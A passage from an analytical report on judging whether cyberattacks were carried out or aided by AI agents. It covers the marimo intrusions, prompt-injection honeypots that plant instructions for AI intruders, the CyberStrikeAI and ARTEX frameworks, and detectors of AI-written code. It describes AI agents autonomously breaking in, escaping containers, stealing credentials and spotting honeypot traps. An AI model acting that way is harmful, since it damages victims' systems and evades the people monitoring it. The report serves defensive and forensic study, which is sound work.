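First, the attacker requested six database tables by name, although nothing on the gateway identified the application that used the database. The names resemble those in Langflow, a tool for building AI workflows, except for "credential", which is not a table in any tagged Langflow release. Clark reasons that nobody would put such a mixture in a tested script, whereas a model could produce it from general knowledge of similar applications. But the attacker had asked the database for a list of its tables eight seconds before requesting "credential". If the database returned the list, the attacker could have read the name there. The listing command, as Clark prints it, contains a quoting error that would make it fail, and in that case the names were guesses. A person working from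 a general list of promising table names could have made the same guesses.

Clark's next sign is a comment in Chinese, "See what else we can do", above a block of commands that searched for passwords. Clark concedes that a person could leave such a comment, but argues that a person could not do so while working from six addresses at "sub-second cadence". This argument is weaker than it looks because the spread of addresses came from the Cloudflare service and would be the same for a person. The pace was also much slower than sub-second. Clark says elsewhere that the attacker sent one block about every ten seconds, and the five blocks with published times came 8 to 22 seconds apart.

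The commands also produced output suited to a machine reader. They printed dividers between results, limited some output to 30 or 40 lines, and turned off the feature that shows long output one page at a time. Short, divided output suits a language model, which can process only a limited amount of text at once, but it also suits any other program that processes the results.

The last sign is that the attacker used values from earlier results. One block printed a file containing the database password, and a command 13 seconds later used that password. The attacker also picked a secret from a list that Amazon's service had returned 20 seconds earlier.

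| Sign | Could a skilled person with scripts produce it? | Could an ordinary scanner produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 cloud calls from 11 addresses in 22 seconds | Yes | Yes |
| Database copied in under two minutes | Yes, with prepared commands | Only if someone built it for this route |
| Tables requested by name | Yes, from a general list | Yes, from a general list |
| Comment about what to do next | Yes, as a leftover | Unlikely |
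| Divided and shortened output | Yes, if a program reads it | Yes |
| Password reused within 13 seconds | Yes, but there is little time | Only if its author planned for that file |

An authorised test could produce every sign in the table, whether or not it used an agent. Clark does not discuss that possibility, and the systems' owners would have to rule it out.

A person using scripts could have produced any one of the rows. To produce all of them, that person would have had to find the password, put it into a prepared command, choose a table and then request six tables, all within 43 seconds. Someone with good templates might manage this, so "likely" describes the agent's role more fairly than Clark's "clear-cut".

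The claim also covers only part of the attack. Clark's timeline shows a 48-minute pause between the end of the marimo session and the first cloud call. A person may have looked at the stolen credentials during that time and decided to continue, which would make the attack semi-autonomous. In the text, Clark instead mentions a four-minute gap and puts the whole attack at under an hour, although the timeline adds up to about 69 minutes. The Hacker News reports a little over an hour. These discrepancies don't undermine the finding about the gateway, but evidence from tempo depends on accurate times, so investigators should recalculate the gaps from the original log.

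### The intrusion of 29 May

Sysdig recorded another attack through the same marimo flaw 19 days later. This time Sysdig had planted an instruction in an error message. Clark (2026) reports in *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* that the attacker's software read the message and requested the address the instruction referred to.

This is better evidence than anything from 10 May, because Sysdig set the test in advance and did not have to interpret the attacker's style afterwards. Clark argues that a person would skip over such an instruction. But the request could still have come from a simple crawler that requests every address it finds without understanding the text. A defender could check for this by also planting a few bare addresses, or by writing an instruction that requires understanding to follow. The attacker's software also repeated back some invisible text, but any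 program that copies raw terminal output would do that.

Clark also points out that the attacker tested the method for delivering code before relying on it, first by sending the word "hello" and then by sending "hello" and "world" in separate pieces. Careful programmers do this too. The application ran in a container, an isolated environment on a larger machine. The attacker checked for several ways out, found one that was open, and then used another credential from the container to read the passwords stored for the whole group of machines. Clark says each step responded to the result of the last but gives no times for them, so a reader cannot tell whether an agent adapted in seconds or a person took an hour.

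Sysdig later summarised the attack as fully automated, with "no human at the keyboard". The planted instruction is evidence that a model was reading the server's replies at that moment, but it cannot rule out human supervision.

### A decoy that tests for understanding

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, had already built a decoy that used planted text, described in *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024). The researchers put deliberately vulnerable servers on ten internet addresses and hid messages to language models in the login banner, in files and in the output of common commands. In one message, they asked the reader to enter a secret command followed by the name of the first US president. If an intruder complied, they used a further message to ask about its original purpose, to get it to reveal its instructions.

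An ordinary bot cannot answer such a question, but a curious person can, so the researchers also timed the replies. In their own tests, agents running on GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds, faster than a person can read and type. Most ordinary bots were just as fast, so timing distinguishes agents only from people, and the planted text is still needed to distinguish them from bots.

In about three months, the servers recorded 8,130,731 interaction attempts and eight potential agents. One session passed both tests, with a median response time of 1.7 seconds. In another, the intruder followed the planted text but often waited more than ten seconds between commands. Reworr and Volkov think this intruder was probably a person.

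The experiment had no independent check on who or what was behind a session, so its false-positive rate is unknown. With about eight million attempts, one false alarm per million would be enough to produce eight detections. The count could also be too low, because an agent that ignored the planted text would look like an ordinary bot.

Both parts of Palisade's method, the timing test and the planted instructions, have become less reliable. The intruder in Sysdig's first case took 8 to 22 seconds between the timed blocks, so the timing test would probably have classed it as a person. Pasquini and colleagues, who include Reworr, found in 2026 that planted instructions are generally unreliable against frontier models such as Claude Opus 5 and immediately reveal the trap. They also cite a test in which an attacking agent correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when given a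 list of telltale clues, compared with 19% without it. A honeypot that catches few agents today may be catching only those that don't check for traps.

### Error rates for classifying intruders

Pasquini and colleagues built decoys that require an agent to name its model or write a short text to get passwords, instead of planting instructions for it to follow. They tested 15 models. On two decoys, they identified the right model in 90% to 92% of runs by using the declared name where it looked valid and the writing style otherwise. Most of that accuracy came from the declared names. Writing style alone gave the right answer in only 45% of runs on one decoy and 54% on the other, when the test runs resembled the training runs.

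Shell commands, which victims are more likely to have, can also distinguish models. Pasquini and colleagues describe an earlier system called Trace that identified the right model family from an agent's commands in 98% of sessions. The candidates were seven models, one per family, all attacking in a single scenario much like the one Trace was trained on, so an error rate of 2% is probably the best case.

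In all of these tests, the researchers already knew that an agent was attacking. Trace and the writing-style classifier always choose from a list of models, so they would name a model even if the intruder were human. Their error rates are useful once other evidence has established that an agent was present, but they don't measure how often these methods would mistake a person or a script for an agent.

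Traces of the framework provide better evidence on that question. One of the decoys displayed several passwords in a log, and some frameworks hide part of a password before the model reads it. If the intruder tried to log in with the shortened version, it was almost certainly working through such a framework, because a person reading the same log would have seen the whole password. The researchers also had the decoy hold a request open for 150 seconds to see when the intruder gave up, and they checked whether several requests arrived at once. With these clues, they correctly identified which of four frameworks was in use in 92% of runs. Three of the misses were sessions of four to six requests, too short for any of the clues to appear.

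### CyberStrikeAI and the three servers

Investigators have more often recognised a framework by finding the server that runs it. *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026) describes Microsoft's investigation of an attack on an internet service provider. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026), the attacker was querying subscriber records about seven minutes after the first recovered command, and within 13 minutes had placed webshells on three more servers. The compromised machines communicated with an address that served the web console of CyberStrikeAI, a platform built for authorised security tests.

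CyberStrikeAI can run agents that plan and carry out attacks. It also has functions for managing webshells and controlling compromised machines, which a person could presumably use directly. Microsoft therefore said that the connection does not show "how work was divided between the operator and AI capabilities".

The pattern of actions is some further evidence of an AI agent. After failures, the attacker changed accounts, service names and routes, and repaired a program that had misread data because of differences in case and spacing. When direct outside connections failed, the attacker turned one of the provider's servers into a relay within minutes. Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) adds that after one failed attempt to probe a database service, the attacker changed a setting from 26 to 28 bytes and a time limit from six to eight seconds. A script can also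 step through such values, but its author is less likely to have foreseen the faulty program, so the repair is stronger evidence of an agent, particularly if the log shows that it took seconds.

Decipher attributes the small adjustments to the agent and writes that the operation set up the relay "autonomously", which goes further than Microsoft did. ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026) reports Microsoft's assessment that AI sped up the cycle of failing and retrying, but that the evidence does not establish full autonomy. The 13 minutes cover only what Microsoft could observe, so an attacker who had spent a week preparing scripts would appear equally fast.

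Microsoft also found seven other intrusions, at organisations including a government body, a retailer and a national rail operator. *Attackers use AI to target Linux systems at key firms* (Geller, 2026) calls these likely AI-enabled attacks. According to ThreatRoundup, they share a way of naming tasks, a command style and a quick cycle of failure and correction, but Microsoft could not tie them to one console, operator or campaign. These similarities are a weaker match than a console on the attacker's server, because unrelated attackers who use the same agent can leave similar records.

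### One framework, several degrees of involvement

TrendAI, the enterprise security division of Trend Micro, examined three exposed servers that attackers had used against organisations in Japan. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) summarises the results. On the server that ran CyberStrikeAI, 44 agents divided the work, from finding weaknesses to writing reports. The server held reports on at least 19 organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan, all in the same format with an index of evidence. TrendAI took this uniformity as a sign that the platform had produced the reports through a structured process, since an operator's own notes would have varied.

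People ran the attacks in the other two cases. In one, which lasted 24 days, a language model sped up planning and toolmaking. In the other, an experienced operator who ran at least six campaigns between January and October 2026 used AI only to develop tools and scripts. TrendAI could tell the cases apart because it had the attackers' own scripts, logs and command histories. An organisation with only a few minutes of each attack in its own logs might well have called all three automated.

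ARTEX, another agent framework for security testing, has spread much more widely. Its developer published it in July 2026 and withdrew it on 8 October after attackers began using it. YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) reports that the FBI warned on 13 November that copies, modified versions and a paid edition were still in use. The security company ReversingLabs sorted 184 samples into 11 families, some under other names. The operator behind the attack on the internet provider also switched to a renamed version of ARTEX, on the same server that had run CyberStrikeAI.

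A match with ARTEX does not identify the model, because the software has no built-in model and each user connects one. It does make DeepSeek's Flash models more likely, since the FBI found that they were the most common on the attacker-controlled installations whose data it had. A match is even weaker evidence of who the attacker is. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) lists six groups that have used it, including Salt Typhoon and Onyx Sleet. Microsoft uses "Typhoon" for groups from China and "Sleet" for groups from North Korea.

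The owner of an ARTEX server may not have been the only person controlling it. Someone circulated a copy of ARTEX with a backdoor that let outsiders control the computer running it. Users downloaded this copy about 9,000 times, and 62 installations visible on the internet were running it in early November. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found no public report that anyone had used the backdoor, but investigators who trace an attack to an ARTEX server should check which copy it ran.

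How much the agents do also varies among ARTEX users. Microsoft says the six groups used it to speed up their existing methods for exploring networks, attacking passwords and exploiting web applications. In another case, Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX to search the code-sharing site GitHub for secrets belonging to applications that connect to an organisation's accounts. Microsoft says that agents acting for the attackers then used the compromised applications inside the organisations, which is a much stronger claim than saying that the attackers had ARTEX.

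Finding the framework therefore supports only the claim that the attacker had software capable of running an autonomous attack and used a server where it was installed. To conclude that an agent chose the steps, an investigator also needs session logs or a pattern of quick adaptation in the victim's records. The match does not rule out an authorised test either, since both CyberStrikeAI and ARTEX were intended for authorised testing.

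### Perplexity's blocked agent

Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, described evidence of both speed and adaptation in an unsuccessful attack from late October and early November 2026. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reports that a wave of new accounts sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes, an average of roughly 62 per second, with a peak above 200. The attacker used more than 40 accounts and about 290 intermediate addresses, and signed up again whenever an account reached its limit.

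Most of this activity is consistent with an automated scanner. The attacker tried 28,000 guessed addresses within Perplexity's programming interface and made 3,681 lookups for stored files, as a program with a long list of names would. A programmer could also easily write a rule in advance to change accounts when one reaches a limit. The attacker also tried to make Perplexity's servers fetch a forbidden internal address and, when that failed, tried other ways of writing the address and several forms of redirection. These changes respond to a failure, but security testers know them well, and a tool could run through them in order.

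When a site blocked requests from a command-line program, the attacker switched to a full web browser, used it to collect the site's code, and inspected the traffic. This change of method is harder than others to explain as a script working through a preset list, but a skilled person would do the same, and the published account does not give the time between the block and the switch.

The better evidence came from an exposed server that held more than 10,000 files from live campaigns, including scripts, logs and material taken from targets. These files tied the operation to CAIRN, an open-source agent framework. Perplexity concluded that the agent had worked almost entirely on its own towards a fixed goal of obtaining cloud credentials that would give access to two new frontier models. Without the files, Perplexity's own logs would also have been consistent with a person running several scanning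 tools over two weeks.

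## Traces of AI authorship in code and text

An investigator without session logs may still have code or text from the attack, such as an exploit script, malware or a phishing email. Its style and content can suggest that a language model helped write it. But this is weak evidence of whether a person or an AI agent carried out the attack, because either can run a script the other wrote.

### Features that suggest a language model

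Analysts look mainly for tutorial-like comments, invented facts, uniform formatting and code that does nothing useful. The way models learn and work plausibly explains all four.

A script written by an AI model may explain at length what an obvious line does. Models learn to code partly from public tutorials, which explain every step, and chatbot developers also train them to give replies that users can follow. Someone writing an attack tool for private use seldom has a reason to include such explanations, although someone who sells or shares tools does.

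Models invent facts because they write what is likely to come next and may not check whether it is true. Descriptions of vulnerabilities usually include an identifier and a severity score, so a model may supply both even if neither exists. People also get facts wrong, but often by copying or misremembering a source that an investigator can sometimes find.

A model also tends to repeat one common way of doing something, so names, spacing and error messages may follow one pattern throughout a script. A script that a person has used for years is more likely to contain abbreviations, abandoned experiments and code copied from elsewhere. Uniform spacing alone is weak evidence because many programmers format their code with automatic tools.

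A model may write code that serves no purpose, such as options nobody asked for or handling for errors that cannot occur, because similar programs contain these features. An attacker may also ask a model for useless code to make malware look harmless.

AI authorship is harder to judge in messages than in code. Models write fluent, evenly structured prose, but so do many people, and a spelling checker removes the mistakes that once gave phishing emails away. Text left over from the conversation with the model, such as a closing offer to make the email more formal, is a better clue than style because it preserves part of the model's reply to the attacker.

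### Google's two-factor authentication case

The best-known case of judging AI authorship from style is a Python script that Google Threat Intelligence Group described on 11 May 2026. Prominent criminal groups were planning a joint attack on many systems at once. Their script bypassed the second identity check (two-factor authentication) in a popular open-source tool for administering systems through a web browser, but the attacker still needed a valid username and password. Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* explains that the tool's developer had hard-coded an assumption about what to trust, which contradicted the tool's own login rules.

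Google informed the tool's maker, which fixed the flaw. Fortune (2026) reports that Google also informed law enforcement and disrupted the operation before it did any damage, but Google says only that its discovery "may have prevented" the exploit's use. Errors in the attackers' implementation probably also hindered them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026).

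Google's evidence for AI was in the script, which had many educational docstrings (notes in a Python program that explain what each part does). One included an invented Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) score, a rating of a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. The script also had detailed help menus, a neat set of definitions for coloured text, and a textbook format that Google considers highly characteristic of the data models are trained on.

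The invented score is the strongest of these signs of AI authorship. The vulnerable tool's maker did not yet know about the flaw, so no official score existed to copy, and an attacker does not need one to break in. A person might still make up a score to advertise an exploit to buyers. Help menus and coloured text are much weaker evidence, since people often include them in tools they mean to share.

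Outsiders can't take the analysis much further because Google named neither the tool nor the criminals. CyberScoop's *Google spotted an AI-developed zero-day before attackers could use it* reports that Google also withheld how it found the exploit. Google is confident that the model was neither its own Gemini nor Anthropic's Mythos. It has Gemini's records, which could support ruling out Gemini, but CyberScoop gives no basis for ruling out Mythos. The published traces support the claim that some model took part, but they don't identify which one.

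### "Leveraged" and "likely leveraged"

The wording of Google's assessment differs between copies. Google's own page states "high confidence that the actor leveraged an AI model" to help find the flaw and turn it into a weapon. SecurityWeek's *Google Detects First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit* and Pan (2026), a news story from the day of publication titled *Criminal Hackers Used AI to Find, Weaponize Software Flaw, Google Says*, both quote the sentence with "likely leveraged" instead. traeai's *GTIG AI 威胁追踪器*, a repost of Google's text under a Chinese heading, also has "likely". Google apparently changed the sentence, but it is unclear which version came first.

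The word "likely" matters because likelihood and confidence are different. The version with "likely" means that Google has good grounds for thinking AI use is more probable than not, but most readers will take the version without it to mean that AI use is nearly certain. Anyone who quotes the assessment should therefore say which version they are quoting.

Both versions also join two claims, that AI helped discover the flaw and that AI helped weaponize it. The traces in the script support only the second. If a person had found the flaw by reading the tool's code and then asked a model for a script, the script could contain the same docstrings and invented score. CyberScoop reports that Google was fairly confident of meaningful AI use throughout the process but had "yet to determine" whether AI found the flaw. Google's report does give a reason, unrelated to the script's style, to suspect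 that it did: models are good at finding this type of flaw.

A model very probably helped write the script, but "high confidence" is too strong for the discovery, even with "likely" added.

Press accounts often merged the two claims. Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) describes what may be the first known case of criminals using AI "to discover and weaponize" a zero-day. The Hacker News' *Zero-Day 2FA Bypass for Mass Exploitation* (2026) says the exploit was "likely developed" with AI, but in the same sentence calls the case the first malicious use of AI for both discovery and exploit generation. Axios and CyberScoop also describe the flaw as a bug in a Python script. The script was the attackers' exploit, so readers could wrongly conclude that Google had found signs of AI in the flawed software.

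The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Google Detects First AI-Generated Zero-Day Attack Code Used by State-Backed Hackers* (2026) makes the strongest claims. It attributes the exploit to state-backed groups from North Korea, China and Russia, and states that AI systems developed and tested attack scripts autonomously. Google had attributed the exploit to criminals and described state-backed groups' work elsewhere in the same report. The summary thus turned a judgement about the style of one script into claims about who was responsible and whether the AI acted autonomously.

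### Decoy code in CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM

Google's report also covers two malware families, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, from intrusions against Ukrainian organisations. It links these intrusions to Russia. Both families contain decoy code, which has no part in the attack and makes the program look more ordinary.

Comments in CANFAIL mark certain blocks of code as unused. Google concludes that the attacker probably asked a model for a large amount of inactive code, and that the model labelled it as such. The comments are a convincing trace of AI authorship because a person using decoy code to hide malicious code would have little reason to label the decoy, whereas a model that explains everything it writes could easily do so.

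LONGSTREAM, a downloader that fetches further malware, checks the system's daylight-saving status 32 times, although its task doesn't require this information. It also contains coherent but inactive code for administrative jobs. An ordinary program that inserts junk code could produce the repeated checks, so they are weak evidence of AI on their own. The inactive code is better evidence because a simple junk generator probably wouldn't produce believable administrative code. Google hedges when discussing these details, using "suggests" and "likely", but its introduction to the two families states without qualification that their decoy code is AI-generated.

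In both cases, the evidence concerns the decoys, so a person could have written the working part of the malware and asked a model only for the decoys.

### VoidLink's development files

Analysts found no such clues in VoidLink, a more ambitious piece of malware. Researchers at the security company Check Point found the first samples in December 2025. VoidLink is a framework for controlling Linux machines, especially in cloud systems, and has more than 30 add-on modules. The researchers judged from the malware itself that its makers were highly skilled developers in a Chinese-affiliated environment, fluent in several programming languages. They took it for the work of a coordinated team.

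The developer then left a directory open on a server. According to Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026), it contained source code, plans, test results and helper files from TRAE, a ByteDance programming environment with a built-in AI assistant. The helper files, which TRAE creates automatically, preserved key parts of the developer's instructions to the model. In one instruction, the developer asked for a design and a work plan based on a small existing codebase.

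The plan set out more than 30 weeks of work for three teams, each with its own programming language. The earliest document was dated 27 November 2025. A test report dated 4 December recorded more than 88,000 lines of code in a program that already worked, and by then someone had uploaded a compiled copy to VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service. The researchers concluded that the teams existed only in the plan and that one person had probably directed an AI assistant to do the work of all three.

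They also found that the source code very closely matched the coding rules in the plan. When they gave the same documents to a model in TRAE, it produced code that resembled VoidLink in structure and content. This shows that a model could have built VoidLink from the plan, but a human team following such detailed instructions might also have produced similar code. The helper files and the dates are stronger evidence, because the files record instructions to a model and a team of people could hardly have written so much working code in a week. The upload to VirusTotal also provides a date from outside the developer's own files.

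VoidLink's documents could also have misled an investigator about who was behind it. The plan alone would have been written evidence of a well-funded organisation with three departments.

Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) notes that only the developer's mistake exposed the use of AI. It advises analysts to treat AI involvement in malware development as the default working assumption, even without visible signs. This is good advice about which explanations to consider, since the researchers' first interpretation was wrong. But it would be a mistake to base conclusions on that assumption, because an analyst could then report AI use in any case without evidence.

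### How well detectors work

Some automatic detectors learn from labelled examples of human-written and machine-written code, using features such as layout, names or program structure. Others, such as Fast-DetectGPT, estimate how likely a language model would be to produce each word, since people's word choices tend to differ from a model's.

Detectors made for prose work poorly on code. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) tested seven of them on code and found serious problems, which it attributes to differences in grammar and meaning between code and ordinary language. *Whitespaces Don't Lie* (2026) notes that even on prose, a detector trained on text from one family of models may fail on text from another.

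Detectors made for code can do very well on code like their training data but much worse on other kinds. In *Droid*, Orel, Paul and colleagues (2025) collected 1.06 million code samples in seven programming languages, with the machine-written ones from 43 models. They scored detectors by F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of machine-written samples caught, and is 100 for a perfect detector. Their larger detector averaged 97 across general software, answers to programming contests and research code. A smaller version trained only on general software scored 99 on that kind of code but 54 on contest answers.

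They also tested disguised samples, for which they had told models to write like a person or trained them to prefer human-like code.

| Detector | Human code recognised as human | Disguised AI code caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero, a commercial service | 53% | 10% |
| M4, made for prose | 40% | 73% |
| DroidDetect-Large | 98% | 92% |

M4 misclassified 60% of the human code, so it is less useful than it looks. DroidDetect-Large did far better, but it had been trained on the same kinds of disguise as the test used, so its result is probably close to the best case.

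Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) later ran a larger and harder test, *AICD Bench*, with 2 million samples, 77 models and nine languages. For one task, they trained detectors on contest-style code in Python, Java and C++, then tested them on other languages and other kinds of code. The average F1 score, giving human and machine code equal weight, fell from 63 on familiar material to 42 on new languages and 20 on new kinds of code. Over the whole test, every detector they had trained did worse than random guessing. Fast-DetectGPT, which needed no training, also did slightly worse than random guessing.

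Unbalanced training data may be part of the problem. *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026), an entry in a competition with a similar task, reports that about 457,000 of the 500,000 training samples were in Python. A detector can do well on such data by learning to recognize machine-written Python, which helps little with other languages.

The errors on human code are especially worrying for attribution. In AICD Bench, all the detectors wrongly flagged some of the same human samples. On inspection, these samples showed no consistent AI-like features, such as wordy comments or repetitive patterns. They were just unlike the human code in the training data. Flags from three detectors are therefore not three independent pieces of evidence.

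Identifying which model wrote the code is even harder. The best detector recognised 81% of OpenAI samples, but these came from only two closely related models. It assigned 7% of DeepSeek samples to the right family and misclassified 48% of StarCoder samples as human-written. Orel and colleagues suggest that StarCoder's code looks more human because the model was trained mostly on open-source code written by people.

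The best detector also labelled 58% of the benchmark's hybrid samples as fully AI-written. These samples are human code that a model rewrote or completed. An attacker who wrote an exploit and then had a model tidy it could easily produce such code, and labelling it fully AI-written would hide the attacker's part in writing it.

Neither collection includes malware as a category. Both exclude very long files, code that a standard parser cannot read, and code with non-English documentation, so scrambled malware or a script with Russian comments would be unlike anything in them. The newest models in AICD Bench, such as Gemini 2.5, date from 2025, so its scores are a poor guide to models from late 2026.

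### What a flag is worth

Even a good detector can be wrong most of the time when it raises a flag. This depends on the base rate, here the proportion of comparable scripts that AI wrote. If that proportion is *p*, the detector catches a share *c* of AI-written scripts and it wrongly flags a share *w* of the others, then

share of flags that are right = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*w*)

The share of a detector's flags that are correct depends on how many of the scripts it checks are AI-written. Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI-written scripts and wrongly flags 10% of others. If 100 of 1,000 scripts are AI-written, it correctly flags 80 and wrongly flags 90, so only 47% of its flags are right. If 600 are AI-written, the same detector correctly flags 480 and wrongly flags 40, so 92% of its flags are right.

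Published rates support a similar conclusion. The best detector in AICD Bench chose between four labels: human, AI, hybrid and disguised AI. It labelled 78.1% of AI code and 7.4% of human code as AI. If an investigator also counts the hybrid and disguised AI labels as flags, those rates rise to 97.2% and 23.3%. The table applies each pair of rates to 1,000 scripts, assuming for simplicity that each script was written entirely by a human or entirely by AI.

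| Detector and rule | AI-written scripts | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative detector | 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Illustrative detector | 600 | 480 | 40 | 92% |
| AICD Bench, "AI" label only | 100 | 78 | 67 | 54% |
| AICD Bench, "AI" label only | 600 | 469 | 30 | 94% |
| AICD Bench, any AI-related label | 100 | 97 | 210 | 32% |
| AICD Bench, any AI-related label | 600 | 583 | 93 | 86% |

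The more inclusive rule misses almost no AI-written code but wrongly flags about three times as many human authors. It could help an analyst choose which files to examine first, but it is a poor basis for a public statement.

The reliability of a negative result also depends on the base rate. Of the scripts that the illustrative detector does not flag, about 2% are AI-written in the first case and 25% in the second. If most attackers use AI, the lack of a flag is weak evidence that a person worked alone.

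Nobody has a reliable base rate for AI authorship among attack scripts. Investigators can still report how the conclusion changes over a reasonable range of base rates, or use the ratio of the two detection rates (8 to 1 for the illustrative detector) as a likelihood ratio when they combine the flag with other evidence. Readers would learn very little from being told only that a detector with "80% accuracy" flagged the script.

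### Removed traces, planted traces and ordinary use

Attackers can remove comments, change names and reformat code without affecting how a program works, so a script with no signs of AI may still be AI-written. An attacker working without AI might also imitate a model's style to hide personal habits or to look like a beginner. The makers of Olympic Destroyer forged a Rich header, which is much harder than faking a chatty comment.

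Investigators can test a trace by checking whether it fits the rest of the file. If an elaborate comment describes a different function from the one below it, the mismatch may come from a careless edit, a model's mistake or a deliberate plant. Investigators cannot tell which from the comment's style, but an earlier draft or the prompt might show them. This is why VoidLink's helper files were more useful as evidence than any comment in its code.

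Traces of AI authorship are also becoming less informative because legitimate programmers increasingly use AI. Check Point observes that ordinary software development moved during 2025 towards agents that write code from written specifications, and VoidLink's developer used a commercial product in much the same way. A security team that finds an unfamiliar script with tutorial-like comments on a server can no longer take the comments as a sign of an intruder, because the company's own administrator may have generated the script with a chatbot.

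The spread of AI also makes it harder to train detectors. The "human" samples in Droid include code from after AI coding assistants became popular, and Orel and colleagues acknowledge that some of it may be partly AI-written. To reduce the problem, they removed the 7% of human samples that an earlier version of their detector classified with the least confidence. This improved the scores slightly, but a detector trained only on clear examples may do worse on code by programmers whose style has come to resemble a model's.

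As AI use grows, a detector's flags are more often correct, but each one adds less to what an investigator could already assume. If 90% of attack scripts are AI-written, 99% of the illustrative detector's flags are correct, but an investigator who guessed "AI" every time would already be right in 90% of cases.

AI authorship is also weaker evidence of an attacker's skill level than it once was. According to Check Point, solid evidence of AI-written malware before VoidLink came mainly from inexperienced attackers or from malware that largely copied open-source tools. VoidLink's developer knew the subject well and used AI to work faster. The more useful finding for defenders is that one person could build in a week what looked like many months of work by a team. The researchers learned this from the dates and plans on an exposed server.

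## Whether AI found the vulnerability

The claim that AI found the flaw is the hardest of the five claims inside "AI did it" to establish from outside. The search happens on the finder's own machine, perhaps months before the attack, and leaves nothing on the victim's network. The exploit doesn't necessarily show how anyone found the flaw. A person or a model may have discovered it by reading the code, or a fuzzer (a program that feeds malformed input to software and watches for crashes) may have found it by chance. The attacker may also have bought the flaw without knowing how the seller found it.

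More than one person or group can find the same flaw, so investigators need to say whose discovery they mean. In July 2026, researchers at the security company Searchlight Cyber used an AI model to find wp2shell, a flaw in the website software WordPress. Attackers later exploited it, but they could have read about the flaw rather than used AI to find it themselves.

### The finder's records and public credits

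The best evidence is the finder's own record of the search. Searchlight Cyber's *wp2shell* (2026) names the model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, and reports that the search took about ten hours and $25 of computing. CyberInsider's *AI helped uncover WordPress wp2shell RCE now exploited in attacks* adds that the researcher, Adam Kues, gave the model a clean copy of the current WordPress code and told it to avoid changelogs and patch comparisons. He adapted his prompt from one for hard mathematical problems. An outsider can judge the claim from this much detail, but the session log would be better because it would also show any hints Kues gave during the search.

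Attackers seldom publish such accounts, but a provider may see them searching. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw a group it calls UNC2814 tell Gemini to act as a security expert and look for flaws in router software. These prompts are evidence that the group searched for new flaws, but not that the search succeeded. Another group, APT45, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse flaws already listed in the public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Those prompts are not evidence of discovery, since other people had already found the flaws.

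CVE records often credit whoever found a flaw. The format has a separate credit type for tools, but finders don't have to use it, and a researcher who used a model can give only their own name. A credit to an AI tool is therefore some evidence that AI found the flaw, but a missing credit is hardly any evidence that it didn't.

### The type of flaw

Google used the type of flaw as evidence that AI had found it in its May 2026 case, in which criminals had an exploit for bypassing two-factor authentication. Among older tools, fuzzers detect crashes, and static analysis tools, which examine code without running it, detect known dangerous patterns, such as outside input reaching a sensitive function. The login flaw involved neither, since the code ran as written but contradicted the software's own rules. According to Google, leading models are good at finding such contradictions because they can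 infer what the developer intended and compare it with what the code does.

This is a good reason to doubt that a fuzzer found the flaw, but people also read code for its intention, and Google's own report has evidence that people find logic flaws. It describes attackers experimenting with an add-on for Claude Code based on more than 85,000 vulnerability cases, which the Chinese platform WooYun collected between 2010 and 2016. The add-on was meant to steer the model towards logic flaws that it might otherwise fail to prioritise. The cases are older than today's language models, so the attackers were using human work to make a model better at finding the kind of flaw that Google treats as a sign of AI. Google also accepts that models struggle with complicated permission rules in business software.

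A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under another. Suppose that logic flaws make up 50% of what models find, 40% of what human reviewers find and 2% of what fuzzers find. These percentages are invented, and nobody seems to have good figures for the real ones. With them, the likelihood ratio for a logic flaw is 25 when comparing a model with a fuzzer, but only 1.25 when comparing a model with a person. In Google's case the main alternative to AI is a skilled person, and the type of flaw is very weak evidence against that explanation.

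The type of flaw is also poor evidence that AI did not find it. Researchers using AI found the two PHP2Shell flaws of October 2026, which OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) classifies as memory errors. Fuzzers are designed to find such errors, so an investigator who relied on the type of flaw would have wrongly credited a fuzzer.

### The time between a patch and an exploit

Anyone who compares the code before and after a patch can see roughly where the flaw was, as the exploit_agent system did. An exploit that appears within hours of a patch may therefore be evidence that AI wrote the exploit, but not that AI found the flaw, because somebody had to find it before the maker could fix it. Similarly, the use of AI to exploit a known flaw is not evidence that AI found it. The DFIR Report found that attackers used Claude Code to support a mass attack, but the flaw they exploited, React2Shell,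 was already in the 2025 catalogue.

An attack before the patch is more informative, since the attacker can't have learned about the flaw from the fix. The attacker may still have stolen or bought the details, or heard them from someone else. Even if the attacker found the flaw independently, the timing doesn't show whether they used AI.

### Rerunning the search

An investigator might give the vulnerable code to a model and see whether it finds the flaw. A success shows that the model can find the flaw now, but not that a model found it then. A fair rerun would need at least the following:

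- A model that attackers could have used at the time, with training data that ends before the disclosure. A newer model may be more capable, or may have learned the answer from published accounts.
- No access to the internet, the patch or later versions of the code. Telling the model not to look, as Kues did, is weaker than making it impossible.
- The whole program and a general request to look for flaws. Someone who points the model to the right file has already done much of the search.
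- A count of every attempt, including those that found nothing and those that reported flaws that don't exist.
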